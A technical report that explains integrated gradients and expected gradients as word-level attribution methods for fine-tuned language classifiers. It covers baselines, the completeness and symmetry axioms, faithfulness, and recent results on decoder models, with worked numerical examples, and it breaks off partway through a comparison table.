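# Expected gradients and integrated gradients as explanations of fine-tuned language classifiers

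## What does a word-by-word explanation of a text classifier claim?

Integrated gradients and expected gradients are two methods for explaining a neural network's output. When the network is a text classifier, such as one that sorts film reviews into positive and negative, each method gives every word a score for its part in the result. Software usually displays the scores as a heat map by shading the words. Developers use these displays to look for faults in a classifier, and a product may show them to its users as the reasons for a result. Both methods calculate the scores by comparing the text with a reference input. Integrated gradients uses one reference, while expected gradients averages over many.

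The classifiers in this report are fine-tuned language models, built in a way that *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) made standard. Devlin and colleagues first trained a network on unlabelled text from books and the English Wikipedia, mainly by hiding 15% of the tokens (words or pieces of words) and training the network to predict them. They then added one small output layer for the task and trained the whole network further on labelled examples. Even the smaller version of BERT has 110 million parameters, so nobody can find the reason for a label by looking through them.

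### From a sentence to a probability

Hugging Face's tutorial *Behind the pipeline* shows how a classifier fine-tuned on SST-2, a standard collection of sentences from film reviews, processes two sentences. The classifier is based on DistilBERT, a smaller relative of BERT. One of the two sentences, "I hate this so much!", can serve as a short review.

A tokenizer first splits the sentence into six tokens, the five words and the exclamation mark. BERT's vocabulary has about 30,000 entries, and the tokenizer splits any word not among them into several pieces. It replaces each token with its number in the vocabulary, so "hate" becomes 5223. It also adds special tokens that don't stand for words, a classification token (CLS) at the front and a separator (SEP) at the end. The other sentence in the tutorial is longer, at 16 tokens, and the model processes the two together, so the tokenizer adds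 eight padding tokens (PAD) to the shorter one. The attention mask, a row of ones and zeros, marks the padding as positions to ignore.

The first layer of the model replaces each token's number with an embedding, a vector of 768 numbers learned in training. BERT adds two more vectors to the embedding, one for the token's position and one for the sentence it belongs to, since some tasks involve a pair of sentences. The later layers update the vector at each position using the vectors at the other positions, and the vector at the CLS position comes to summarize the whole text. The output layer turns the final CLS vector into a raw score, or logit, for each class. For the short review, the logits are 4.17 for "negative" and −3.35 for "positive". The softmax function then raises *e* to the power of each logit and divides each result by their total, which gives probabilities of 0.9995 and 0.0005.

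### One number per word

An attribution is the score that an explanation method gives a token for its part in a prediction. For a text of *T* tokens, the method returns *T* scores, which *More Than Words* (2021) writes as φ₁ to φ_T. If the scores are signed, a large positive score means that the token raised the output being explained, a large negative score means that the token lowered it, and a score near zero means that the token had little influence. In the review above, "hate" would probably have a large positive score for the class "negative".

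A method has to compute that score through the embeddings because vocabulary numbers are arbitrary labels. "Hate" is token 5223, but token 5224 is not a slightly stronger form of it, so it makes no sense to measure how the output changes when the number goes up a little. The entries of an embedding vary continuously, so a method can measure how the output responds to each of them. This gives 768 scores for "hate" alone, and as *Distilling neural networks into skipgram-level decision lists* (2020) points out, the single dimensions of an embedding have no meaning that a person could interpret. The method therefore has to reduce the 768 scores to one.

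The simplest way to get one score per token is to add up the scores of its embedding dimensions. This suits integrated and expected gradients because both methods divide a difference in output among the dimensions, so a token's sum is its share of that difference. The mean is the sum divided by the number of dimensions, so it ranks the tokens in the same order. The main alternative is the L2 norm, the square root of the sum of the squared scores. *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (2022) reports that earlier studies used both the mean and the L2 norm.

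The L2 norm discards the sign of a token's contribution. In a three-dimensional embedding, a token with the scores 0.5, −0.4 and 0.1 has a sum of 0.2 and a norm of about 0.65. A second token with the scores −0.5, 0.4 and −0.1 has a sum of −0.2 and the same norm. The first token favours the class and the second counts against it, but an unsigned heat-map shades them alike. In "a charming cast in a dull film", both adjectives might appear dark, without showing which one supported the label. The norm can also change the ranking, since a third token with the scores 0.3, 0 and 0 would rank first by sum and last by norm. And because norms cannot cancel, the scores no longer add up to a difference in output.

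Even so, unsigned scores have done better than signed ones in some tests. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) planted artificial tokens that determined the label in training texts, and checked whether explanations of the resulting BERT classifiers ranked those tokens at the top. Across nine combinations of dataset and planted pattern, the L2 norm of the plain gradient found between 0.87 and 1.00 of the planted tokens, while the mean of the same gradient found between 0.34 and 0.46. The mean is admittedly a weak baseline, since it measures the effect of raising all 768 embedding entries equally, a change that corresponds to no word. But in *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers*, Zafar, Donini and colleagues (2021) also found that multiplying gradients by the embedding and keeping the sign gave much worse results in most cases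 than taking the L2 norm. A comparison of two attribution methods therefore means little unless both use the same reduction.

### The gradient and where it fails

The gradient of the output is a list of slopes, one for each input number. Each slope is the rate at which the output changes when that number changes very slightly. In a linear model, the output is a weighted sum of the inputs, so each slope is a weight, and the weight times the input's value is what that input adds to the total. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017), which introduced integrated gradients, treats the gradient times the input as the natural first attempt at attribution for a neural network. In a network, however, the slope at one point describes how the output changes only very near that point.

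Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, give a small network that shows what goes wrong. It computes

f(x₁, x₂) = min(x₁ + x₂, 1).

Suppose that a classifier's score for "negative" is f(x₁, x₂) = min(1, x₁ + x₂), where x₁ is 1 if a review contains the word "dull" and 0 if it does not, and x₂ is defined the same way for "lifeless". Either word alone is enough for the full score of 1. If a review contains both, the sum is 2, and lowering x₁ to 0.99 reduces the sum to 1.99 but leaves the score at 1. The slope for x₁ is therefore zero, as is the slope for x₂, and multiplying the slopes by the inputs still gives zero. Yet the entire score depends on these two words, because f(0, 0) = 0. Deleting one word at a time does not reveal this dependence either, because f(0, 1) and f(1, 0) are both 1.

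When a classifier's output saturates, it levels off, and the gradient vanishes for the inputs that raised it. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) shows this in a large image classifier, whose output for the correct class rises quickly as a picture emerges from a blank image and then hardly changes. Text also gives many opportunities for saturation, since a reviewer who dislikes a film tends to say so more than once.

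The final conversion to probabilities causes a milder kind of saturation. At a probability *p*, the slope of the probability with respect to the gap between the two logits is *p*(1 − *p*). This is about 0.0005 for the short review, compared with 0.25 for an undecided classifier. If a classifier computes its probability from a single logit, as those of Bastings and colleagues did, this factor shrinks the gradients of all tokens equally and does not change their ranking. Integrated gradients adds up gradients from many points where the factor differs, so its ranking can change. This is consistent with their finding that explaining the probability instead of the logit altered the results of integrated gradients but made little difference to the other gradient-based methods.

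### Compared with what?

The same small function shows why "how much did this word contribute?" is an incomplete question: the correct answer depends on which review is used for comparison. If the comparison review lacks only "dull", the word contributed nothing, because the output is 1 either way. If it lacks both words, the output has risen by 1, and each word contributed half of the rise because the two inputs affect the output in the same way.

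Sundararajan and colleagues observe that when people blame an outcome on a cause, they implicitly compare the outcome with what would have happened without that cause. Miller's review of social science research on this habit, cited in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020), concludes that an explanation always answers a question of the form "Why P rather than Q?" Merrick and Taly (2019) apply this to machine learning in *The Explanation Game*. They argue that if grading software gives a student's work a B+, it should be compared with work that got an A−, not with all the submissions.

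They also show the difference on a model of loan defaults, using Shapley values, a scoring scheme from game theory. The model gave a high-income applicant a risk score of 0.28, high enough for a rejection. Measured against all applications, the applicant's credit score, income and debt-to-income ratio each received an attribution of 0.00. Measured against accepted applications only, they received 0.02, 0.02 and 0.03. These numbers are small and come from a table of five features, not from text, but the second comparison adds three reasons to the list that the applicant might see.

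A baseline is the reference input against which a method explains a prediction. A black picture is a common baseline for images, but text has no equally obvious blank input. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend all-zero embeddings, which correspond to no token in the vocabulary. Others use the padding token, the unknown-word token, or the mask token that hid words during pretraining. Shrikumar and colleagues suggest that the user start by asking "what am I interested in measuring differences against?" A baseline can also help a method avoid the saturation problem. The small function's output was still rising somewhere between (0, 0) and (1, 1), so a method that accumulates slopes along the path between them will credit both words.

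### Faithfulness, plausibility and stability

A heat-map makes a claim about which parts of the text mattered more to the classifier than others, and the claim can be false. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation faithful to the extent that it reflects how the model actually reached its decision, and plausible to the extent that it convinces people. An explanation can easily be plausible without being faithful. Bastings and colleagues cite studies of BERT classifiers that had learned to ignore most of a film review whenever it contained a rating such as "7 / 10". A faithful heat-map of such a classifier would darken the digits. A person asked to mark the most informative words would probably choose the adjectives, so a heat-map that darkened those instead would be more convincing but wrong about what the classifier used.

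Inspecting a heat-map more closely does not show whether it is faithful to the classifier. In another example from the same paper, four methods explain one BERT prediction about a sentence from a film review. The token "eastwood" has the highest score under one method, the lowest under two, and a middling score under integrated gradients. A developer who suspects that actors' names sway the classifier could take these scores as evidence for or against that suspicion. Jacovi and Goldberg hold that human judgement should play no part in assessing faithfulness, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the classifier is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Its users would learn when to trust the classifier and make better decisions, although the highlights bear no relation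 to how the classifier works. *ICE* (2026) compared the tokens that explanations selected with those that human annotators had marked. For every model tested, the overlap had almost no correlation with the paper's measure of faithfulness (below 0.04 in absolute value).

Measuring faithfulness is harder. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) lists several measures that are not equivalent, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes validation as an open problem. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) criticises most definitions as informal and proposes, as one condition, that the scores should predict the effects of specified interventions to within a stated tolerance. Any such standard allows degrees of faithfulness. Because an explanation simplifies and so loses something, Jacovi and Goldberg would rather know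 how faithful a method is for a given model and task than whether it is faithful or not.

Stability, meaning how little the scores change when something that should not matter changes, is separate from faithfulness. A method that always highlighted the first word would be perfectly stable but would reveal nothing about the classifier. An unstable method is not necessarily unfaithful either. Zafar and colleagues trained pairs of classifiers that differed only in the random starting values of the layers added on top of the pretrained model. The two classifiers in a pair agreed on the vast majority of predictions, yet their explanations often ranked different words highest. The methods may have been erratic, or the classifiers may have relied on different words to reach the same label, which is possible when a review contains several damning words. Some researchers treat stability as a sign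 of faithfulness. *Towards Transparent AI* (2025), a survey, describes a test that substitutes words without affecting the decision and counts steady scores in a method's favour. This test depends on the assumption that a model which makes the same decision about two similar texts reached both decisions in the same way.

Integrated gradients requires the user to choose one baseline, and its scores depend on that choice. *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors* (Erion, Janizek and colleagues, 2019), which introduced expected gradients, notes that black pixels cannot come out as important when the baseline is a black image. Expected gradients averages over many baselines, usually drawn from the training data, but a word's positive scores against some baselines may cancel its negative scores against others. The choice between one baseline and many matters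 for a fine-tuned language classifier if it makes the word scores more faithful or more stable.

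## How do integrated gradients score words against a single baseline?

Integrated gradients measures the slope of the output at many points between the baseline and the input, instead of only at the input, where the output may have levelled off. Let x be the input, x′ the baseline and F the output, such as the logit or the probability of one class. Every point on the straight line between baseline and input has the form x′ + α(x − x′), where α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. Sundararajan and colleagues define the score of the i-th input number as

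IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα.

The integral is the average slope of the output for that number along the line, and the factor in front is the distance the number moves. A slope times a distance is a change in output, so the score is the part of the output's change that comes from moving that number.

Integrated gradients solve the saturation problem in the two-word function f(x₁, x₂) = min(x₁ + x₂, 1), where the plain gradient scored both "dull" and "lifeless" zero. With a baseline that contains neither word, the line runs through the points (α, α), where the function's value is min(2α, 1). Both slopes are 1 until α reaches 0.5 and 0 after that. The average slope is 0.5 for each input, and each input moves a distance of 1, so each word scores 0.5. If the baseline lacks only "dull", the line runs from (0, 1) to (1, 1), the function stays at 1, and both words score zero.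 The scores match the common-sense answers for both comparisons.

### Completeness and the other axioms

In the first comparison, the scores add up to 1, which is exactly how much the output rose. Sundararajan and colleagues call this property completeness, and it follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus. Let g(α) = F(x′ + α(x − x′)) be the output at each point on the line, so that g(0) = F(x′) and g(1) = F(x). By the chain rule, the slope of g is the sum of the slopes for the separate input numbers, each times the distance that its number moves:

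g′(α) = Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ.

The integral of g′ from 0 to 1 is g(1) − g(0). Integrating the right-hand side term by term gives the scores, so

Σᵢ IGᵢ(x) = F(x) − F(x′).

The function may have kinks, like the one at α = 0.5 above, as long as it is continuous and has a slope almost everywhere. For a text, the sum covers every embedding entry of every token.

The paper lists several other properties that an attribution method ought to have, and integrated gradients has them all:

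- Sensitivity: if the input and the baseline differ in one feature and their outputs differ, that feature has a non-zero score, while a feature that the function ignores scores zero.
- Implementation invariance: two networks that compute the same function give the same scores, however their insides differ.
- Linearity: the scores for a weighted sum of two networks are the same weighted sum of their separate scores.
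- Symmetry: two interchangeable inputs have equal scores if their values are equal in the input and equal in the baseline.

Many methods share most of these properties. Any route from the baseline to the input gives complete scores, including one that adds "dull" first and then "lifeless". On that route, the output rises from 0 to 1 as "dull" is added and doesn't change as "lifeless" is added, so "dull" scores 1 and "lifeless" scores 0. Sundararajan and colleagues show that the straight line is the only single route that always preserves symmetry, but averages over several routes can preserve it too. For example, the Shapley–Shubik method from economics averages over every order in which the features could change. For the function min(x₁, x₂), with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3), integrated gradients gives the whole score to x₁ because x₁ is the smaller number all along the line,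 while Shapley–Shubik gives each input one half. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one of these answers is somewhat subjective.

The axioms are also silent on the choice of baseline. They hold for a sensible baseline and for an absurd one.

### From a sentence to token scores

A computer replaces the integral with a sum over a finite number of points. Seldon's *Integrated gradients for transformers models*, a tutorial for the Alibi explanation library, does this for the DistilBERT film-review classifier that produced the probabilities for "I hate this so much!"

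1. Split the text into tokens and pass them through the embedding layer. The result is a table X with one row per token and 768 columns.
2. Build a baseline text of the same length by replacing each ordinary token with, for example, the padding token, and pass it through the same layer to get a second table X′.
3. Choose the output F, usually the logit or probability of the class that the classifier predicted for the real text.
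4. For k = 1, 2, …, m, compute the intermediate table X′ + (k/m)(X − X′).
5. Run each intermediate table through the rest of the network and compute the gradient of F with respect to every entry.
6. Average the m gradients entry by entry.
7. Multiply each entry of the average by the matching entry of X − X′.
8. Add up each row, which leaves one signed score per token.
9. Add up the token scores and compare the total with F(X) − F(X′).

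All the tokens move together, so at k/m = 0.3, every row that differs between the two tables is 30% word and 70% baseline. The tutorial follows this outline, except that it uses a more refined rule than equal spacing to pick the intermediate points. The classifier labels the sentence "I love you, I like you, but I also kind of dislike you" negative, and "dislike" has a positive score while "love" has a negative one.

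The last step checks whether the sum uses enough points. With m = 5, the two-word function has a slope of 1 at the first two points and 0 at the other three, so each word scores 0.4 and the total is 0.8 instead of 1. With m = 25, twelve of the points have a slope of 1, so each word scores 0.48 and the total is 0.96, which is within the 5% error that Sundararajan and colleagues accept. They advise using more points if the error is larger. Passing this check shows only that the arithmetic is accurate, and it can't reveal a bad baseline because completeness holds for every baseline.

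Sundararajan and colleagues also applied the method to a classifier that predicts what type of answer a question calls for. Many high-scoring words made sense, such as "how many" for a numeric answer. But in a question about the basketball player Charles Oakley, the name "charles" counted as evidence for a yes-or-no answer. The classifier was a small convolutional network, not a fine-tuned language model.

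### Tokens that always score zero

If an input number has the same value in the baseline, its score is zero whatever the slopes are, because the factor xᵢ − x′ᵢ is zero. Black pixels therefore always score zero against a black baseline, as does any token that appears at the same position in the input and baseline texts.

Seldon deliberately keeps the special tokens CLS and SEP in the baseline, so both score zero. Sundararajan and colleagues did much the same with a translation system, setting every embedding to zero except those of the start and end markers. These markers normally surround any text given to the network, even an empty one, so a comparison between a text and a blank should leave them unchanged. The output layer of a BERT classifier also takes its input from the CLS position. If CLS changed along with the words, part of the difference in output would be attributed to CLS itself,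 and that share would be of little use to a reader.

However, a token that is kept fixed scores zero because the input and the baseline do not differ at that position, whether or not the classifier uses the token. Seldon's second example shows how this can mislead. Seldon trains DistilBERT on film reviews from a dataset that keeps only the 10,000 most common words and replaces all others with the unknown-word token. One negative review contains the phrase "his performance was quite", followed by an unknown word that was presumably an adjective. The procedure treats the unknown-word token as special and keeps it fixed, so that position scores zero even if the classifier has learned that rare adjectives tend to appear in bad reviews.

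### What should stand for a missing word?

The choice of baseline can change the scores even for a very simple classifier. Suppose a classifier gives each token a fixed number of points towards "negative" and adds them up: 3 for "dull", 1 for "film" and 0 for "the". If the baseline token is worth 0 points, the scores are 3, 1 and 0. If it is worth 2 points, they are 1, −1 and −2. The ranking is the same, but "film" now counts as evidence against the label instead of for it. In a nonlinear network, the ranking can change too, because a different baseline changes the points at which the gradients are taken.

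Sundararajan and colleagues want a baseline to have an output near zero and to convey a complete absence of signal. The first condition suits an image classifier with many classes, where a black picture can have a low probability for each. With two classes, the probabilities add up to 1, so the closest equivalent is 0.5 for both. If the baseline instead has a probability of 0.9 for "positive", the word scores add up to only 0.09 for a review with a probability of 0.99, and to −0.85 for a review with a probability of 0.05. With a neutral baseline, the totals would be 0.49 and −0.45. A developer can check whether a baseline is neutral by running it through the classifier, preferably at several lengths, since the baseline has as many tokens as the text.

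The all-zero vector represents the absence of an embedding. The original paper recommends it for text because training tends to give unimportant words short embeddings, so a vector of length zero should represent a word with no importance. The evidence came from the small question classifier and the translation system, both older than BERT. Even where this reasoning holds for single words, a fine-tuned classifier may not give a neutral output for a text made entirely of zero vectors.

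Seldon describes the padding token, which stands for the empty space after the end of a text, as neutral. In normal use, though, the attention mask hides padding from the network. The mask cannot be changed gradually, so Seldon's procedure keeps the mask of the real text throughout. At the baseline, the network therefore attends to padding in positions where it has only ever processed words, and it never learned in training that padding there means "nothing here".

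The unknown-word token represents a word that is present but unrecognised. BERT's tokenizer rarely produces it for ordinary English, but it is common in Seldon's film-review data, so the classifier could have learned which class rare words tend to predict. Using this token as the baseline may therefore give the classifier a more familiar input but a less neutral one.

A mask token represents a word as present but hidden. This token appeared throughout BERT's pretraining, so it is less foreign to the model than the zero vector. But most of each pretraining text was visible, while a baseline made entirely of masks provides no context for predicting the hidden words. Fine-tuning usually involves no masks, so it doesn't train the classifier to give an undecided answer on such a text.

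Another option is the average of the embeddings in the training data. It stands for a word with nothing distinctive about it, which is an appealing idea of absence. The average of many word vectors is still not itself a word, and a network's output on an average input can be far from its average output on the separate inputs. (Expected gradients averages the scores from many baselines, not the baselines themselves.)

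All of these choices rest on someone's intuition about what is blank. Tan (2022), in *Maximum Entropy Baseline for Integrated Gradients*, objects that a value can be uninformative to people, or typical of the data, without being uninformative to the model. For a classifier that separates black pictures from white ones, a black baseline is one of the two answers. Tan's alternative is to search for the input on which the classifier is least certain. The measure of uncertainty is the entropy of the predicted probabilities,

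H = −Σ p log p,

where the sum runs over the classes. It is largest when all classes are equally likely, which for two classes means 0.5 each. The search starts from some input and repeatedly adjusts it to raise the entropy. The result does not depend on the text that needs explaining, so one search can serve many predictions.

Tan tested the idea on artificial tables in which only certain features determined the label, so the correct explanation was known. The scores came closest to that explanation when the baseline was near the point of greatest entropy. For handwritten digits, where no correct explanation exists, Tan used a blend of several explanation methods as a stand-in and found a similar pattern, though it was weaker for some networks. None of these experiments involved text.

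The maximum-entropy baseline makes the classifier's output as neutral as the search can, but it may still have content. For example, a review with one glowing sentence and one scathing sentence might also score 0.5. Sundararajan and colleagues describe a related problem with images. A tiny, carefully chosen change to a picture of a microscope can bring its "elephant" score to zero, but the picture still shows a microscope, and its features would contaminate the attributions if it were used as the baseline. A search through embeddings could end at a similarly artificial point, so a developer has to check both that the output is neutral and that the baseline has no content.

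### Between the baseline and the sentence

A realistic baseline solves only part of the problem, because the method also needs gradients at all the points between the baseline and the input. For a picture, an intermediate point is a darker version of the same picture, which a camera could have taken, but for a text it is a sequence of vectors that don't correspond to words. The tokens in BERT's vocabulary are isolated points in the embedding space, and the point halfway between "hate" and the padding token is very unlikely to be one of them. No tokenizer could produce it, so the network never processed anything like it in training.

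Training shaped the network's output at real texts but left its behaviour between them largely unconstrained. Completeness still holds, because the total depends only on the two ends of the line. But how that total is divided among the words depends on the slopes along the line, just as the split between "dull" and "lifeless" depended on the route. If the network behaves oddly partway along, a word can gain or lose credit for reasons unrelated to how the classifier handles real reviews.

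Sundararajan and colleagues speculate that the rival Shapley–Shubik method may distort attributions because it evaluates mixtures of the input and the baseline, which may be unlike anything in the training data. The worry applies at least as strongly to their own method, integrated gradients, on text. A Shapley–Shubik mixture can consist of whole tokens, some from the review and some from the baseline, while integrated gradients blends the tokens themselves. Sanyal and Ren's discretized integrated gradients adapts the path to the discrete set of embeddings that language models use.

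### Decoder language models

In 2026, two papers made these objections more precise for decoder language models. A decoder model, such as Meta's Llama, predicts each token using only the tokens before it, whereas BERT uses the text on both sides. Developers can also fine-tune decoder models as classifiers, but the experiments below concern next-token prediction and question answering.

Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026), in *Jacobian Scopes*, applied integrated gradients with an all-zero baseline to a small Llama model. In their example, the model predicts that a person is "liberal", and the size of the plain gradient points to the word "Columbia" earlier in the text. Integrated gradients instead gave very large scores to the first few tokens, which obscured "Columbia". To find out why, they plotted the gradients at separate points on the line from the baseline to the real text. Near the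 baseline, at α of about 0.01, the gradients were large and fell off roughly exponentially from the first token onwards. At intermediate points, function words such as "and" often ranked highest. The pattern approached that of the plain gradient only near the real text.

They attribute the pile-up to attention sinks, the tendency of decoder models to attend heavily to the earliest tokens, whatever they are. When every embedding is close to zero, little else distinguishes the positions. The gradients are also large there, so this part of the line dominates the average.

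The diagnosis is convincing but limited, because it rests on one sentence and on a human judgement that the model ought to have used "Columbia" as the decisive word. The authors also ran a broader test on six models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. They replaced the highest-scoring 5%, 10% and 20% of tokens with zeros, recorded how far the log-probability of the correct next token fell, and combined the three falls into one score. A larger fall suggests a more faithful ranking. For story passages on the larger Llama model, integrated gradients scored 0.69, the gradient times the input scored 1.12, and a random choice of tokens scored 0.23.

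Integrated gradients did clearly worse than gradient times input in six of the twelve combinations of model and task, about equally well in five, and better in one. All four Qwen results were near-ties, so the damage from the zero baseline varies between model families. The one better result came from the larger Gemma model on translation, and it disappeared when Liu and colleagues replaced tokens with padding instead of zeros. Their paper calls for some caution because it proposes competing methods, but the comparison between the two older methods does not depend on the new ones.

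One possible remedy is a baseline that replaces less of the input. *Real Images, Worse Judgments* (Jiang, Ning and colleagues, 2026) applied integrated gradients to models that process both text and images. The baseline kept the special tokens and the standard wording of the prompt template, and replaced only the user's text with padding and the image with a black one. With this baseline, a decoder model would still have ordinary tokens at the start of the sequence, where attention sinks form, and those tokens would score zero. This should reduce the pile-up, but Jiang and colleagues used the baseline for a case study and did not compare it with an all-zero one.

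*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* argues that a baseline represents missing information only if the model has learned to treat it that way. The paper's own model, Steerling-8B, learned to restore masked tokens in passages where anywhere from none to all of the tokens were masked, so a passage made entirely of masks is a familiar input to it. Ordinary decoder models never train on masks, and according to the paper, zero vectors and padding are unfamiliar inputs that these models never learned to interpret as missing information.

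BERT only partly meets this standard, because it trained on masks but always with most of the sentence visible. The paper mentions earlier work by Madsen and colleagues that added masking during fine-tuning, which would bring a classifier closer to the standard. The paper also describes every point on the line from the mask to the word as a state on which the model trained, but training replaced whole tokens and never blended them. A familiar baseline therefore makes one end of the line more trustworthy but leaves the middle no less artificial. The paper relies on this reasoning to support its choice of baseline and doesn't compare baselines.

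Nguyen, Prasad and colleagues (2025) report results in *GRAINS* that suggest the opposite. They used attributions to steer models, which means changing a model's behaviour by adding a vector to its internal activations as it runs. For each of 50 sample questions, they used integrated gradients to find the three tokens that most favoured a good answer and the three that most favoured a bad one. They then replaced those tokens with a baseline, a neutral embedding such as a zero vector or a mask, and computed the steering vector from the resulting changes in the activations.

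On an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, average accuracy on three question sets rose from 50.1% without steering to 52.8% when the method picked tokens at random, 55.4% with plain gradients, 58.2% with SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input) and 59.8% with integrated gradients. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that integrated gradients was the most reliable of the gradient methods they tried, though SmoothGrad was slightly ahead on one of the three sets. How useful the chosen tokens were for steering is only indirect evidence of faithfulness. In a more direct test, Nguyen and colleagues removed tokens and found that the signs of the scores were right. The model's preference for the good answer grew without the most negative tokens and shrank without the most positive ones.

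Differences in method may explain why the two studies' findings conflict. Nguyen and colleagues did not test gradient times input, the older method that beat or matched integrated gradients in most of Liu and colleagues' comparisons. They also summed signed scores, so large entries of opposite sign at the early positions could cancel, whereas Liu and colleagues took the norm, which prevents this. Finally, Nguyen and colleagues explained a different output, the log-probability of the good answer minus that of the bad one. Because integrated gradients is linear, the scores for this difference equal the scores for the good answer minus those for the bad one. If the first few tokens receive similarly inflated scores for both answers, most of the inflation cancels. A developer can do the same for a fine-tuned classifier with two logits by explaining the difference between them instead of either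 one alone.

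## How do expected gradients average over many baselines?

Expected gradients scores a word by averaging its integrated gradients scores over many baselines. Erion, Janizek, Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee introduced the method for two reasons. First, users of integrated gradients often pick a baseline arbitrarily, because in many fields it is unclear which input represents a lack of information. Second, Erion and colleagues wanted to use attributions while a network was still training, and integrated gradients was too slow for that.

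Their paper is mainly about attribution priors, which are penalties that push a network towards attributions with some desired property. Ordinary training adjusts a network to reduce its error on labelled examples. With an attribution prior, training reduces

error + λ × penalty,

where the penalty depends on the attributions and λ sets its weight. If a film-review classifier relied on actors' names, for example, a developer could penalise large scores for names. The paper's own experiments used images, gene expression and patient records, not text.

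The network changes at every training step, so each step needs new attributions. The original paper on integrated gradients recommends 20 to 300 gradient computations for each attribution. Erion and colleagues report that an earlier attempt to train with integrated gradients took up to 30 times as long as standard training, and using several baselines per example would have multiplied the computation again.

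### From two integrals to one average

Let IGᵢ(x, x′) be the integrated gradients score of the i-th input number against the baseline x′, and suppose that the baselines follow a distribution D with density p. Expected gradients is the average score over that distribution:

EGᵢ(x) = ∫ IGᵢ(x, x′) p(x′) dx′.

For a finite background set in which every text is equally likely, this is just the mean of the separate scores. Writing out the definition of IGᵢ shows that the formula contains two integrals, one over the baselines and one over the points on each line:

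EGᵢ(x) = ∫ [(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα] p(x′) dx′.

Both integrals are averages. The inner one is the average slope when α is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and the outer one is the average over baselines from D. They can therefore merge into a single expectation over a random baseline and a random α:

EGᵢ(x) = E[(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ], with x′ ~ D and α ~ U(0, 1).

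Random draws can estimate any expectation. For each of k draws, a computer picks a baseline x′⁽ʲ⁾ and a position αⱼ together, computes the gradient at that one point, and multiplies it by the distance from that baseline. The estimate is the mean of the k results:

(1/k) Σⱼ (xᵢ − x′⁽ʲ⁾ᵢ) × ∂F(x′⁽ʲ⁾ + αⱼ(x − x′⁽ʲ⁾))/∂xᵢ.

Averaging integrated gradients over 100 baselines, with 50 points for each, takes 5,000 gradients. Expected gradients can instead use one random point on the line between each baseline and the input, which takes 100 gradients. This estimate is noisier but has the same expected value.

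Erion and colleagues found that a single draw per example was enough during training. Networks train on small batches of examples, so the researchers shifted each batch by one place and used each example's neighbour as its baseline. This added one gradient call per training step without reading any extra data. A score from one draw is crude, but the errors average out over thousands of steps. A user who explains one prediction of a finished classifier doesn't have later steps to average over and needs many more draws.

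### What the scores add up to

Completeness carries over from integrated gradients in one line. For each baseline, the scores add up to F(x) − F(x′). Averaging both sides over the baselines leaves F(x) unchanged, since it does not depend on the baseline, and gives

Σᵢ EGᵢ(x) = F(x) − E[F(x′)].

The two-word function min(x₁ + x₂, 1) again gives an output of 1 for a review that contains both "dull" and "lifeless". In this example, half of the background reviews contain neither word and half contain only "lifeless". As before, each word scores 0.5 against a review with neither word and 0 against one with "lifeless", so expected gradients gives each word the average, 0.25. The two scores add up to 0.5, which equals the review's output of 1 minus the average background output of 0.5.

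Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, worked out how the other axioms change when a distribution replaces the single baseline. Implementation invariance, linearity and the rule that an ignored feature scores zero need no change. Symmetry now guarantees equal scores for two inputs with equal values only if swapping them changes neither the model's output nor the distribution of baselines. If one word is common in the background set and another is rare, the two can score differently even though the classifier treats them alike.

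Averaging over baselines weakens the sensitivity axiom. If the baselines differ from the input in only one feature, that feature must have a non-zero score only when the average output over the baselines differs from the output on the input. For example, "film" is worth 1 in the earlier classifier that adds up points. If half of the baselines replace it with a word worth 0 and the other half with a word worth 2, "film" scores 1 against the first half and −1 against the second. Its average score is zero, although the classifier uses the word and every baseline differs from the review at that position.

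The axioms offer little help in choosing between the two methods, since both satisfy them in some form. The axioms also don't single out integrated gradients as strongly as the original paper claimed. Sundararajan and colleagues relied on a cost-sharing theorem, which assumes that extra demand never lowers the total cost, but a network's output can fall when an input grows. Lundstrom and colleagues show that the claim fails without this assumption. They restore a version of the claim by adding an axiom that no score may be negative if moving any feature towards its value in the input never lowers the output. They also cite Lerma and Lucas, who found that the straight line is the simplest but not the only single path that satisfies all the original axioms, including symmetry.

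### Averaging scores is not averaging baselines

Averaging the baselines first and running integrated gradients once from the result can give a different answer from expected gradients. A function with two inputs shows why. Let f(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂ and let the input be (2, 1).

The slope of f with respect to x₁ is x₂, and the slope with respect to x₂ is x₁. Along a straight line from a baseline (b₁, b₂), the average value of each coordinate is the midpoint between its two ends, so

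IG₁ = (x₁ − b₁)(x₂ + b₂)/2 and IG₂ = (x₂ − b₂)(x₁ + b₁)/2.

From the baseline (0, 0), the scores are 2 × 1/2 = 1 and 1 × 2/2 = 1. Suppose the background set consists of (0, 2) and (2, 0). From (0, 2), x₁ rises by 2 while x₂ averages 1.5, so x₁ scores 3. x₂ falls by 1 while x₁ averages 1, so x₂ scores −1. From (2, 0), x₁ stays at 2 and scores 0, while x₂ rises by 1 and scores 2. Expected gradients averages (3, −1) and (0, 2) to get (1.5, 0.5).

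The mean of the two baselines is (1, 1). From there, x₁ rises by 1 while x₂ stays at 1, so the scores are (1, 0).

| Baseline | f at the baseline | Score of x₁ | Score of x₂ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
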